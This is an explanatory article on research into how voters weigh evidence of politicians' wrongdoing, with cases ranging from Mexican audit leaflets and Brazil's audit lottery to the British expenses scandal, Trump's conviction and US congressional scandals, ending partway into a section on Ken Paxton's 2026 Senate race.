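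From then on, the computer could give each participant's favourite candidate positions that the participant disliked. For example, a supporter of abortion rights might learn that her candidate opposed them. The probability of such a surprise was randomly set at 0, 10, 20, 40 or 80 percent for each item.

Participants in the groups where 40 or 80 percent of the information about their favourite candidate was unwelcome lowered their ratings of that candidate, while those in the other three groups did not. From a curve fitted to the results, Redlawsk and colleagues estimated that support kept rising until about 13 percent of the information about a candidate was unwelcome. At about 28 percent, support fell below the level for a candidate with no unwelcome information. In the 80 percent group, fewer than one in five participants still voted for their original favourite.

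Redlawsk and colleagues think anxiety explains the change. In their account, a little bad news prompts supporters to remember what they like about a candidate, but a lot makes them uneasy enough to reconsider. Participants reported more negative feelings as the bad news increased, and fewer once they had seen so much that they switched to another candidate. The researchers acknowledge that this pattern does not prove anxiety caused the change.

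The evidence that a lot of bad news lowers support for a candidate is much stronger than the evidence that a little first raises it. Redlawsk (2002) had also found that support could rise after bad news, but in the later experiment the three groups assigned the smallest amounts of bad news did not differ reliably from one another. Coppock points out that the results fit a simpler account, in which small amounts of information have effects too small to detect and larger amounts move people in the expected direction. The figure of 13 percent, where support supposedly peaks, is especially weak because it is below the average share of information that participants disliked in every group. Few people agree with a candidate about everything, so even participants in the 0 percent group disliked about 15 percent of what they read, on average.

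Readers also can't apply the 28 percent figure to a real scandal, because participants had known their favourites for only seven minutes, they had no opposing party to fear, and most of the bad news concerned policy rather than misconduct. Redlawsk and colleagues expect strong partisans in a general election to keep supporting their candidate for much longer. Still, the participants who saw the most bad news abandoned their candidate, which suggests that attachment doesn't make people immune to evidence.

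### Audit leaflets in Mexico

In *Priors Rule* (2022), Arias, Larreguy and colleagues tested the role of prior beliefs in a real election. Mexico's federal auditors check how municipalities spend money reserved for infrastructure in poor areas. Before the municipal elections of June 2015, the researchers and a civic group, Borde Político, put the auditors' findings on leaflets. They chose 678 voting precincts in 26 municipalities, picked 400 at random, and delivered leaflets to up to 200 households in each. The other 278 precincts received none.

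Each leaflet gave the share of the money that the municipality had spent on unauthorised projects or on projects that did not help the poor. The share ranged from zero to 58 percent and averaged 21 percent. Mayors could not stand for re-election, so voters could punish or reward only the mayor's party. Many still had reason to do so, because 74 percent of those surveyed thought that if a mayor was corrupt, another candidate from the same party probably would be too.

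The researchers could not afford a survey before the election, so they afterwards questioned voters in the precincts without leaflets. They used the average answer in each municipality to estimate what its voters had believed beforehand. About 60 percent of the voters they questioned rated the governing party's misconduct as medium to very high. The researchers then showed these voters the leaflet and asked again, to measure how much it changed their minds.

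Arias and colleagues' model uses a version of Bayes' rule for quantities. Let *μ* be the share of the money that a voter expected the party to have misspent, *s* the share on the leaflet, and *κ* the weight the voter gives the leaflet, from 0 to 1. The voter's new estimate is

*μ* + *κ*(*s* − *μ*).

If a leaflet reports the average figure, that the party misspent 21 percent of the money, and *κ* is 0.5, a voter who had expected 40 percent lowers her estimate to 30.5 percent. One who had expected 10 percent raises his to 15.5 percent. Their estimates move in opposite directions even though neither voter has distorted the evidence. The leaflet is good news to the first voter because she had expected the party to have misspent more.

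The leaflets raised the governing party's vote share by an average of two percentage points. The estimated gain ranged from 0.6 points in the municipality where voters had the highest opinion of the party to 2.9 points where they had the lowest. Turnout also depended on how much the leaflets surprised voters. It fell by about one point where the leaflets reported that 20 to 30 percent of the money had been misspent, which was roughly what people expected, and rose by about half a point where the figure was zero or above 50 percent.

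Lower estimates of corruption can't explain the whole gain, because voters' opinion of the governing party did not improve on average. Arias and colleagues suggest that the leaflets made cautious voters more certain of what to expect from the governing party, and so more willing to stay with it. The gains were larger where voters had been less sure of their opinions, which supports this explanation. The researchers had predicted that pattern, but had not planned their further tests of the explanation in advance. They think the parties' reactions are a less likely cause. Governing parties often responded to the leaflets by claiming that all parties were equally bad, but their rivals campaigned on the findings at least as energetically.

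The evidence about priors is weaker than the evidence that the leaflets changed votes. The precincts that received leaflets were randomly chosen, but the towns that distrusted their government were not, and they may differ from other towns in other ways. The relationship between priors and the party's share of votes cast also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. There is stronger evidence that the party gained less in municipalities where a later survey found that the leaflet had worsened voters' opinions.

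Reardon, in *When Does Information about Corruption Help or Hurt Incumbent Parties?*, warns that publishing audits can help keep corrupt politicians in power when voters expect little of them. Low expectations may also help explain why the field experiments that Incerti pooled found no effect on average, since good and bad surprises would partly cancel out. The Mexican voters still took the auditors' findings into account. A governing party with no misspending gained about three points from the leaflets, while one with the worst record gained almost nothing but lost none of the votes it already had.

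## Why voters who believe an accusation may still back the accused

A voter who believes her party's candidate took a bribe still has to choose between him and his opponent. If she expects the opponent to raise her taxes or appoint judges she opposes, she may vote for him anyway. More proof of the bribe may not change her vote.

### When a supporter defects

A simple rule captures the choice. Let *p* be how likely the supporter thinks it is that the candidate is guilty, from 0 to 1. Let *c* be how much she dislikes the offence, and *D* how much she prefers her own party's candidate to the opponent when she leaves the scandal aside, measured on the same scale as *c*. She defects only if

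*p* × *c* > *D*.

Suppose *c* is 10. A weak partisan with a *D* of 2 defects at *p* = 0.3, because *pc* is 3, which is more than 2. A strong partisan with a *D* of 20 stays even at *p* = 1, when she is certain the accusation is true, because *pc* is only 10. She would defect only if the offence were worse or the opponent more acceptable.

The rule also shows whose votes a disclosure can change. The recording of the governor raised the loyalist's estimate of his guilt from 5 percent to 30. If all the governor's supporters changed their estimates in the same way, and *c* was 10 for each of them, *p* × *c* would rise from 0.5 to 3. He would lose only the supporters whose *D* lay between 0.5 and 3. If most of his supporters strongly prefer his party, he could fail to convince them that he didn't take the bribe and still keep nearly all his votes.

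Real voters don't do this calculation, and the rule omits some factors. The opponent may also have a scandal, which makes defecting less attractive. Some disgusted supporters stay at home instead of switching, which harms the candidate less. The value of *c* may also depend on whether the offender is the voter's own candidate.

### The British expenses scandal

In May 2009 the *Daily Telegraph* began publishing leaked details of expenses claimed by British members of Parliament (MPs), many of them for second homes. The scandal is unusually useful to researchers because it implicated hundreds of politicians at once for similar conduct. In a survey nine months later, 80 percent of voters agreed that the MPs involved should resign. Yet at the 2010 election, being involved lowered an MP's vote share by only about 1.5 points.

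Vivyan, Wagner and Tarlov (2012), in *Representative misconduct, voter perceptions and accountability*, measured belief and voting separately. They counted an MP as implicated if the *Telegraph* had described the MP's expense claims in detail or an official review had demanded money back. By this definition, 418 of 587 MPs were implicated. They matched the MPs to 3,218 voters in a survey that had followed the same people since 2005. Almost half of these voters didn't know whether their MP had overclaimed. Even so, a typical voter was 22 percentage points more likely to think their MP had overclaimed if the MP was implicated.

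Votes changed much less. Among people who had supported the MP and the MP's party before the scandal, those who thought the MP had overclaimed had a 77 percent chance of voting for the MP again, compared with 84 percent for those who did not. Among people who had supported neither, the figures were 9 and 14 percent. For an average voter, who was closer to undecided than either group, the two steps together gave an estimated loss of 1.9 points for an implicated MP. Some voters may have believed their MP had overclaimed because they had already come to dislike the MP. Vivyan and colleagues adjusted for earlier votes and party loyalty, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

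Larcinese and Sircar (2017), in *Crime and punishment the British way*, found that voters thought their own party's MPs were less involved in the scandal, and also favoured them when voting. Party loyalty can therefore protect a politician both by lowering *p* and by raising *D*.

The rule predicts less punishment where voters care more about which party wins. Eggers (2014), in *Partisanship and Electoral Accountability*, found this in the expenses scandal: voters punished implicated MPs less in constituencies where more was at stake between the local parties. MPs in those constituencies were also more likely to be implicated, as one would expect if politicians behave worse when their voters can't easily abandon them. Constituencies differ in other ways, so these patterns don't prove that the partisan stakes were the cause. In a 2011 working paper, Eggers and Fisher also found that voters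 punished the MPs whose abuses seemed most scandalous, while those who had simply claimed the most money tended to retire.

### Undemocratic candidates

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, built a formal model that is close to the defection rule. With a single policy issue, a voter's payoff from a candidate is

−*α*(*x* − *y*)² − *δM*,

where *x* is the policy the voter wants, *y* the policy the candidate offers, and *α* the weight she gives the issue. *M* is 1 if the candidate has taken an undemocratic position and 0 if not, and *δ* is how much she minds. She abandons an undemocratic candidate when *δ* is larger than his advantage on policy. That is the defection rule with *p* set to 1, *δ* in place of *c*, and the policy advantage in place of *D*.

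In a 2018 survey experiment, 1,691 Americans chose between invented candidates for a state legislature. Some candidates had taken undemocratic positions, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party or prosecuting journalists who would not name their sources. Taking such a position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50 percent to 38.3 percent. The loss was 12.9 points among respondents who found the two candidates' policies about equally attractive, but only 3 points among those who strongly preferred one candidate's policies.

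When an undemocratic candidate belonged to the respondent's own party and the opponent did not, 13 percent of those who would otherwise have backed him defected. In the most realistic contests, where a Republican was to the right of a Democrat on both policies, the overall penalty fell to 3.5 points, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to more than nine.

Graham and Svolik also estimate that respondents minded an undemocratic position about half as much when their own party's candidate took it. If this lowers *c* from 10 to 5, a weak partisan with a *D* of 2 will defect only once she is more than 40 percent sure of guilt, instead of 20 percent.

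A special election in Montana in May 2017 provided a test with real votes. The evening before the vote, the Republican candidate for the US House, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who had pressed him about health care. The state's three main newspapers withdrew their endorsements the next morning, but most postal voters had already voted. Gianforte won by six points. Graham and Svolik compared how postal and election-day votes had changed since 2016 in 87 precincts, and estimated that he lost 3.6 points among election-day voters because of the assault. Their figures imply a loss of about eight points in a precinct that had split evenly in 2016, and none where Republicans had won about three-quarters of the vote.

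### Choosing between invented candidates

Graham and Svolik's survey was a *conjoint experiment*, a method that shows how people trade one consideration against another. Respondents see a table comparing two invented candidates, with rows for party, age, policies and so on, and choose between them. A computer fills in most rows at random, so candidates with a scandal are otherwise like those without one, on average. Researchers can then compare how often respondents choose each group.

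Funck and McCabe (2021) used this method in *Partisanship, Information, and the Conditional Effects of Scandal on Voting Decisions* to test whether a scandal matters less when voters know more about the candidates. Each of 2,135 Americans judged three pairs of candidates, always a Democrat against a Republican. Some tables gave only the candidates' party and one item of news. Others added three or eight more facts, including positions on abortion, immigration and government spending. Compared with having no recent news, an accusation reduced a candidate's support by the following number of percentage points.

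| Accusation | Party and news only | Ten facts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment | 26 | 9 |
| Leaking confidential information | 20 | 9 |
| Cheating on a spouse | 12 | 6 |

Most of the fall came with the first three extra facts. News of the scandal stayed in the second row throughout, so respondents probably gave it less weight rather than simply overlooking it. One explanation is that extra facts give people stronger reasons to prefer one candidate, so fewer people are undecided enough for a scandal to change their choice. Even when shown ten facts, respondents did not excuse the conduct. They rated accused candidates much lower on morals, but the accusations did far less damage to ratings of whether a candidate "shares my views".

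Funck and McCabe found no reliable sign that people punished the other party's candidates more than their own, which seems to conflict with the double standard that Graham and Svolik found. The offences may explain the difference, since closing the other side's polling stations helps a voter's own party and a candidate's affair does not. Funck and McCabe's respondents still chose their own party's candidate more than three-quarters of the time when they knew only the candidates' parties and the news about them.

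### Why several scandals may hurt little more than one

Nawara and Bailey (2021) found in *Scandal-ridden campaigns* that one scandal hurt a candidate, but adding several more did not hurt him further. Mandi Bates Bailey describes the experiment in Niskanen Center's *Why scandals don't add up to damage candidates* (2023). They wrote local news items about an invented state senator running for Congress. Some participants read of no scandal, some of sexual misconduct alone, and others of sexual misconduct and several further scandals, such as nepotism. If dislike simply added up, a second offence with a *c* of 10 would double the pressure on a supporter, and a third would drive away even the strong partisan with a *D* of 20.

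Bailey's explanation is *cognitive load*. On this account, people can hold only a few considerations in mind at once, so later scandals don't affect their judgment. Voters may also learn little from another scandal once they have decided that a politician is dishonest, and his least committed supporters may have left after the first. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether the damage comes from the first scandal or the worst one, because the single scandal was always sexual misconduct.

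### Accepting a correction and keeping the candidate

Fact-checking experiments separate belief from support most directly. Before the 2016 election, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, showed Americans true and false statements by Donald Trump, then told them which were which. Trump's supporters believed the false statements less after the correction, but their voting intentions did not change. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, tested fact-checks of a presidential debate and of Trump's convention speech, in which he had described rising crime. These also made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate without changing their opinion of him.

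These results are strong evidence that Trump's supporters could take in unwelcome facts, but weaker evidence that nothing could have reduced his support, because a wrong statistic is a small offence. When *c* is low, the rule predicts hardly any defection even among people who fully accept the correction.

The design of the first experiment also favoured Trump, since participants saw as many of his statements confirmed as corrected. *Does truth matter to voters?* (Aird, Ecker and colleagues, 2018) varied that balance in a test of 370 Australians, using politicians from both sides of Australian politics. Participants thought worse of the politicians and were less willing to vote for them when corrections outnumbered confirmations, but support held when the numbers were equal. *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar* (2020), by several of the same researchers, repeated the unbalanced test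 in the United States and found that feelings towards politicians of both parties fell only very slightly. The design therefore explains part of the apparent difference between the two countries. The rest may reflect weaker party attachment in Australia or the particular politicians, since Trump was far better known and more divisive than most.

### The Access Hollywood tape

The Access Hollywood tape, released in October 2016, left little doubt about *p*, since Trump's voice was on it and he apologised that night. Two days later, in the second presidential debate, he called his words "locker room talk", a defence aimed at *c*.

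Polls moved against Trump, but any large shift was brief. A survey for NBC News and *The Wall Street Journal* that weekend put Hillary Clinton 11 points ahead, up from six in mid-September. An ABC News and *Washington Post* poll a few days later had her lead at four points, up from two. In both cases, the first debate, which most viewers thought she had won, also took place between the two polls, so the tape can't account for all of the change. Given these figures, the survey-based estimate that the tape lowered his support by about 2 percent is plausible.

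Many of Trump's voters did not approve of his conduct. In the national exit poll, 70 percent of voters said his treatment of women bothered them, and he won 46 percent of the vote. Even if everyone who was not bothered had voted for him, at least 16 percent of the electorate, more than a third of his voters, were bothered but backed him anyway. The alternative also mattered, as he beat Clinton by 47 percent to 30 among the 18 percent of voters who disliked both candidates. A vacant Supreme Court seat gave conservatives another reason to put up with him.

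### The 2024 conviction

On 30 May 2024 a New York jury convicted Trump on 34 counts of falsifying business records to conceal a payment to the adult-film actress Stormy Daniels. A few weeks earlier, an ABC News and Ipsos poll had asked his supporters what they would do if a jury found him guilty. Four percent said they would withdraw their support, and another 16 percent said they would reconsider it.

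After the verdict, *The New York Times* and Siena College re-interviewed nearly 2,000 voters from their April and May polls. Trump's lead over Joe Biden in this group had shrunk from three points to one. Of his earlier supporters, 3 percent now backed Biden and 4 percent were undecided. People who disliked both men were especially likely to change their answer, as the rule predicts for voters with a small *D*. Interviewing the same people twice measures change better than comparing two separate polls, but it can't show how long the effect lasted. Within two months, Biden had debated badly and left the race, and a gunman had wounded Trump. Trump went on to win the popular vote by 1.5 points.

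Some Republicans seem to have changed their standards rather than abandon their candidate. In April 2024, YouGov found that 17 percent of Republicans thought a person convicted of a serious crime should be allowed to become president. After the verdict, 58 percent thought so. This is a problem for the rule, which treats *c* as fixed before the voter looks at *D*.

### Does prosecution rally supporters?

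Trump and many commentators claimed that prosecuting him made him stronger. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken after his conviction, 35 percent of Republicans said the verdict made them more likely to vote for him, and 10 percent said less likely. Such answers are poor evidence of the conviction's effect, because people asked how an event changed their opinion often report the opinion they already held, as Graham and Coppock showed in *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021). A Republican who was always going to vote for Trump may say "more likely" to show support.

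The evidence of a rally is better for donors. Brian Hamel told the Niskanen Center that he and Michael Miller had studied about 100 scandals in the House of Representatives between 1980 and 2010. Members raised about 35 percent more money after a scandal broke than before, and about 60 percent more if the news media covered it. The whole increase came after 1994, when contests for control of the House became close. But donors tend to be strong partisans, and many live outside the member's district and can't vote there. When a New York grand jury first indicted Trump in March 2023, Hamel expected the case to bring in money without changing many votes.

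A politician's response may help keep supporters. PsyPost's *Partisanship trumps ethics* describes three experiments in which partisans were more likely to support politicians of their own party who denied or justified misconduct. In a full rally, however, the politician would end up with more support than if the scandal had never happened. General-election polls after Trump's conviction suggest that he lost support.

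The evidence for a rally is stronger in the Republican primary. Trump's average in national primary polls rose from the mid-40s at the time of the first indictment to about 50 percent a month later. He had already been gaining on his main rival, Ron DeSantis, for several weeks, so the indictment can't account for the whole rise. It may still have helped Trump by dominating the news and pushing his rivals to defend him, as DeSantis did when he attacked the prosecutor.

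### Primaries and general elections

Primaries should make it easier to punish a politician, because party members can reject him without helping the other party. Among Graham and Svolik's respondents, undemocratic candidates did lose slightly more support in contests within one party (13.3 points) than in contests between parties (10.4 points). But most states restrict who can vote in a primary, which keeps out the opposing partisans who would punish the candidate most. A politician can therefore win a primary and still lose votes in November. Texas Republicans took that risk when they nominated Ken Paxton in 2026.

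The 2024 elections show that support for an accused candidate depends on who the alternative is. In the exit poll for South Carolina's Republican primary in February, more than a third of voters said Trump would be unfit for the presidency if convicted. They could vote for another Republican, Nikki Haley, and she won about 40 percent. In November the alternative was a Democrat, Kamala Harris, and 94 percent of Republicans nationally voted for Trump, who had by then been convicted of felonies. The electorates differed because South Carolina lets independents and Democrats vote in a Republican primary. Even so, some of the Republicans who had said a conviction would make Trump unfit probably voted for him.

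## How many votes true disclosures cost

Estimates of how much vote share politicians lose because of accurate evidence of wrongdoing range from zero to 32 percentage points. Both extremes are averages from experiments that Incerti pooled, the low one from field experiments and the high one from survey experiments. Losses after real scandals usually fall in between. British MPs lost about 1.5 points in the expenses scandal, and members of the US House of Representatives have lost about four.

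### Why surveys and field experiments disagree

Some people throw the leaflet away unread, which lowers its measured effect, but this can't explain the whole gap between the survey and field results. If news of a bribe reduced a candidate's vote share by 32 points among people who read it, and only one household in four read the leaflet, a field experiment would still find a loss of eight points. For the measured loss to be zero, the leaflets must also have affected their readers much less than the survey questions affected respondents.

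This is partly because respondents lose nothing by rejecting an invented candidate. Funck and McCabe's experiment supports this explanation well, because accusations did much less damage once respondents had other facts to consider, as real voters nearly always do. Incerti sees some promise in conjoint experiments like theirs, but suggests using the results for realistic combinations of characteristics rather than the average effect of corruption across random ones. In Graham and Svolik's survey, the penalty in the most realistic contests was less than a third of the average.

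Respondents who want to look respectable probably inflate the survey figure as well. It is hard to know by how much, because they give the same answer as people who would reject a bribe-taking candidate in a real election.

Leaflets may fail because they don't change what readers think of the politician. The best evidence for this comes from a set of field experiments that researchers planned together.

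### Six coordinated experiments

A single field experiment can miss a modest effect, and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) tried to overcome both problems with the Metaketa project, described in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*. Seven teams planned similar experiments in six countries, registered a joint analysis plan before seeing any data, and committed to publishing the results whatever they were. The Indian team, which meant to inform voters about politicians' criminal records, could not carry out its experiment. The other six experiments took place in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, which had two.

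In the two months before an election, each team privately gave voters accurate information about their politicians by leaflet, text message or video. Brazilian voters learned whether auditors had rejected their mayor's accounts. One Ugandan team sent information about irregularities in local budgets, and the other described candidates' policies and experience. Voters in Benin learned how active their representative was in the National Assembly, and those in Burkina Faso learned about the quality of local services. The Mexican experiment was the audit leaflet study by Arias and colleagues.

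Most teams first asked voters what they thought of the politician, so they could classify the information as good or bad news for each person. After the election they asked people how they had voted. The pooled data contain 24,007 observations. The estimated effect of bad news on support for the politician or party in office was +0.36 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.80 to +3.51. The estimated effect of good news was +0.62 points. Dunning and colleagues then reran the analysis in 18,886 ways to check whether their choices affected the answer, and bad news had a statistically significant effect on votes in only 0.6 percent of them.

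This result is hard to reconcile with losses near 32 points. It is less informative about small losses, because the interval includes a fall of nearly three points, enough to decide many close elections. The project had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the information changed about five votes in a hundred, so it could easily have missed a penalty as small as the one British MPs suffered. Incerti also drew on some of the same experiments, so the two findings of zero are not fully independent.

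In the Metaketa surveys, the information did not, on average, change voters' views of how honest or hard-working their politicians were, and in some countries many people seem not to have understood it. Most of these voters apparently never reached the point of deciding whether to forgive a politician, unlike Donald Trump's supporters, who accepted fact-checks of his claims and still supported him.

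Izzo, Dewan and Wolton (2022), in *Cumulative knowledge in the social sciences*, argue that findings accumulate only if studies are both unbiased and comparable. Metaketa did well on avoiding bias, but its comparability is more doubtful. Only three of its six experiments concerned the misuse of public money, and a voter may reasonably care less about a legislator's silence in debates than about missing funds. Some effects are also hidden in the average. One Ugandan team found that information changed votes for district councillors but not for district chairs. In Mexico the survey showed no clear effect, but in the official results the governing party gained two points where leaflets went out. The Mexican team trusted the official results more, because its method for keeping survey answers secret had confused many voters.

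### Brazil's audit lottery

Disclosures had much larger effects in Brazil, where the federal government began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery in 2003. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each one for about ten days and released their main findings to the press. In São Francisco do Conde, for example, the auditors found that the town had paid 5 million reais for a road worth about 1 million. The contractor later turned out to have given the mayor a flat.

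In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan studied 373 first-term mayors who were eligible for re-election in October 2004. Auditors reported on 168 of their municipalities before the vote and on the other 205 afterwards. A lottery decided the timing, so the second group shows how mayors with similar records fared when voters had not seen the findings. They counted rigged contracts, diverted money and inflated bills as corrupt violations.

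On average, an audit report published before the election lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 3.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. That average combines mayors whom the audits helped with mayors whom they hurt. A pre-election report of two violations lowered the chance of re-election by seven points, and a report of three lowered it by almost fourteen. About 53 percent of mayors with a clean pre-election report won another term, compared with about 20 percent of those with three violations. Among mayors whose reports came out after the election, close to 40 percent won, almost regardless of how many violations the auditors found.

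These figures are chances of winning, not shares of the vote. In a tight race, losing two or three points of the vote can turn a mayor from probable winner to probable loser, so a fourteen-point fall in the chance of re-election does not mean that 14% of voters changed their minds. Among mayors who ran again, an early audit reduced vote share by about 3.2 points on average. That estimate is only marginally significant, and it excludes mayors who decided not to run.

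The evidence that voters punished corruption is good, but the size of the punishment is uncertain. Mayors with four or more violations did slightly better than those with three, and a straight line fitted to all the data shows no significant relationship between the number of violations and how much an early audit hurt a mayor. The relationship becomes clearer when Ferraz and Finan fit a curve or leave out the few most corrupt towns.

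Local radio seems to have magnified the effect in both directions. In towns with one local AM station, an early report of two violations lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by eleven percentage points, while a clean report raised it by seventeen. Few people in small Brazilian towns read newspapers, and radio hosts often took calls about bad services and corruption. But radio stations were not assigned by lottery, so towns with one may differ in other ways. Ferraz and Finan's results held when they adjusted for education, urbanisation, political competition and other media, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured.

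### What broadcasters add

In *Publicizing Malfeasance*, Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder (2020) better isolated the effect of local media by comparing neighbouring precincts within the same Mexican municipality, where antenna power or hills affected how many stations people could receive. Like Ferraz and Finan, they also compared audits published before local elections with audits published afterwards.

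Each additional local radio or television station reduced the governing party's vote share by up to one percentage point if the audit put the party in the worst quarter for diverting money from the poor. If the audit found no unauthorised spending, each station raised the party's share by up to 0.6 points. Stations based outside the municipality made no detectable difference. The average precinct received 18 local stations, but the effect should not be multiplied by 18, because Larreguy and colleagues compared places with slightly different numbers of stations and did not estimate the effect of removing them all.

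In the one-third of precincts that received 20 or more outside stations, additional local stations had no significant effect. Nyhan found that presidential scandals were less likely when national news was crowded, and competition for attention from entertainment and outside news may have had a similar effect on local scandals here.

Larreguy and colleagues observe that local stations had more effect than leaflet campaigns usually do. They suggest that broadcasters can reach more people, frame the debate and help voters coordinate. A radio host can return to the story every morning and explain why the missing drainage money matters, which a single leaflet can't do. Coordination may matter because a voter who wants to abandon the governing party may think it pointless unless her neighbours do the same. If she hears the story on a popular station, she knows many of them have heard it too.

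There is still little evidence for coordination. Three Metaketa teams also presented their information at public gatherings, where voters could see that others were receiving it. Good news presented this way produced a large gain for politicians, mostly because of one experiment, but bad news still had no clear effect.

Opponents can also exploit a published audit more than a research team's leaflet. In Viçosa, a small city in north-eastern Brazil, the challenger publicised the auditors' findings with pamphlets and a large screen in the town centre. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the auditors. However, rival parties in Mexico also campaigned on the findings in Arias and colleagues' leaflets, but the governing party still gained votes.

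Leaflets may also appear weak for a simpler reason. If local radio has already covered an audit, people with and without a leaflet have heard about it, and the experiment measures only what the leaflet adds. A leaflet could therefore have no effect in a town where the news itself had lost the mayor many votes.

### Leaflets that kept people at home

Researchers can also miss an effect if they look only at vote shares. Chong, De La O and colleagues (2015), in *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?*, tested leaflets in 12 Mexican municipalities about a week before the 2009 elections. By then the law barred parties from campaigning, so they could not reply by canvassing. In 150 precincts, the leaflets gave the percentage of an infrastructure fund that the mayor had spent corruptly. In another 300, similar leaflets described the mayor's spending without mentioning corruption,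 so the researchers could separate the effect of the corruption news from the effect of receiving a leaflet.

The corruption leaflets lowered turnout by 1.3 percentage points, from 52 percent. The governing party lost votes equal to 0.43 percent of registered voters, and the challengers together lost 0.86 percent. Each side lost about 2.5 percent of its votes, so their shares of the votes cast barely changed, and a researcher who looked only at shares would have missed the effect.

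Chong and colleagues think the leaflets persuaded some voters that no politician would do better. They found larger effects where the challengers were local congressmen, who have one of the worst reputations in Mexican politics. The leaflets mostly didn't change opinions of the municipal government's honesty, except where they reported very high corruption.

The effects on votes did not rise steadily with the amount of corruption, as these estimates in percentage points of registered voters show.

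| Share of the fund spent corruptly | Municipalities | Turnout | Governing party | Challengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | 8 | −1.8 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| 33–66% | 2 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Over 66% | 2 | −7.0 | −2.6 | −4.5 |

The large fall in turnout comes from only two municipalities, Tonalá and Tlajomulco de Zúñiga, both in the state of Jalisco, so anything else unusual about them could have affected how people there responded. The overall fall of 1.3 points is better established because it draws on all twelve municipalities.

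### Scandals in the US Congress

Studies of the US Congress compare members who had a scandal with similar members who didn't. In *How Voters Punish and Donors Protect Legislators Embroiled in Scandal*, Hamel and Miller (2019) did this for about 100 House scandals between 1980 and 2010, matching members by party, seniority, ideology and previous election result. A scandal reduced a member's vote share by about four percentage points on average. Other estimates of the average loss range from about 5 to 11 points.

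As in Brazil, publicity made a large difference. Hamel told the Niskanen Center that members lost eight points if *The New York Times* covered the scandal within a month, and had no measurable loss if the scandal got no coverage. Some of this gap is probably due to the seriousness of the offences, since the *Times* is more likely to report a bribe than a speeding ticket. Members lost slightly more votes over sex scandals than over financial ones, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had found the reverse.

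Even an eight-point drop seldom ends the career of a politician in a safe seat. About two-thirds of members of Congress involved in a scandal return after the next election, according to LegBranch's *Do members of Congress suffer the consequences of scandal?*

The true penalty may be larger than these comparisons suggest. Hamel and Miller examined the results of members who sought re-election, according to The Journalist's Resource. Members in the worst trouble may retire or resign because they expect to lose, and the average then leaves out the votes they would have lost.

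*The lingering effect of scandals in congressional elections* (2013) reports that scandals reduced members' margins even beyond their first re-election campaign. It also found slightly higher turnout in races with a scandal, and suggests that some people who don't normally vote came out to remove the member. Chong and colleagues' leaflets, by contrast, lowered turnout. American voters may have had more confidence in the challenger, but a weakened incumbent also attracts stronger opponents and more campaigning, which could raise turnout without any public anger.

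### Have the penalties shrunk?

There is good evidence that American politicians now survive scandals for longer. There is moderate evidence that they lose fewer votes over a scandal than they once did, and weak evidence that they lose none.

Hamel and Miller provide the most direct comparison over time. In their data, which end in 2010, they found no loss of vote share from scandals after 1994, so the overall penalty comes from the earlier years. Hamel believes that fierce competition for control of the House made voters stick with their parties, and he guessed in 2023 that nothing had changed since. But the researchers added the comparison only during peer review. With about 100 scandals in total, there are also few cases in each period, so a real penalty of two or three points could be hard to detect.

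Voters may be no more forgiving of scandals than they were before 1994. The vote penalty disappears after that year, but that is also when members began to receive extra donations after a scandal. Hamel and Miller think donors overlook the conduct because losing a seat would endanger the policies they want. If the extra money pays for effective campaigning, it could hide some of the damage the scandal did.

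In *Scandal*, Rottinghaus (2025) uses surveys, experiments and historical records to argue that polarisation, distrust of the media and misinformation have weakened the effect of scandals. He finds that they now do only modest harm to politicians' approval ratings, survival in office and later ambitions. His historical record covers far more cases than Hamel and Miller's, but survival in office is a poor measure of votes. A politician can survive a scandal without facing voters, as Ralph Northam did when he refused to resign as governor of Virginia.

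The change has also differed between institutions. WISH-TV's *Study*, a news report on Rottinghaus's 2023 article, notes that scandals led to more resignations from Congress in the Watergate era and fewer by White House officials in the 1990s. A steady rise in partisanship would not by itself explain this difference.

Another difficulty is that Rottinghaus began his series in 1972, the year of the Watergate break-in. If voters and politicians were unusually strict in the years that followed, some of the later decline is a return to normal. Partisans were forgiving their own politicians long before then. In 1856 Representative Preston Brooks of South Carolina beat Senator Charles Sumner with a cane in the Senate chamber for a speech against slavery. Brooks resigned to prove that his constituents supported him. According to Washington Monthly, they quickly returned him to office, and hundreds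 of southerners sent him new canes.

Fewer people may also hear about each scandal. If candidates lose eight points when a scandal is covered and none when it isn't, an average loss of four points implies that about half of scandals receive coverage. If that share fell to a quarter, the average loss would drop to two points even if voters were as strict as ever. The decline in local reporting that Rottinghaus describes could have lowered the average in this way. But it can't easily explain Hamel and Miller's result, because Hamel described the eight-point loss as confined to the period before 1994, so the loss from covered scandals apparently shrank too.

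Some politicians have still lost votes over scandals since 1994. Greg Gianforte's assault on a reporter reduced his support among election-day voters in Montana in 2017, when party loyalty was at least as strong as in 1994.

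## Comparing a scandal's cost with the national swing

An average penalty can't show how much a scandal hurt one politician. The simplest way to estimate that is to compare him with his party's other candidates on the same ballot. They all faced the same electorate on the same day, so an unpopular president should have hurt them about equally. If he did much worse than the others, the gap is a first estimate of the votes he lost for reasons specific to him. The change in the other candidates' results since the last election shows how much the political climate changed.

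Texas in November 2026 is a good place to make this comparison. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for Senate, had one of the longest records of scandal in American politics, and Texans were also voting for many other statewide offices.

### Paxton's defeat

A grand jury indicted Paxton for securities fraud in 2015, his first year as Texas attorney general. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges in 2024 in return for restitution and community service. Several of his senior aides told the FBI in 2020 that he had abused his office to help a property developer who had donated to his campaign. The Republican-controlled Texas House impeached him in 2023, but the state Senate acquitted him. His wife, a state senator, filed for divorce in 2025. Paxton has denied breaking the law.

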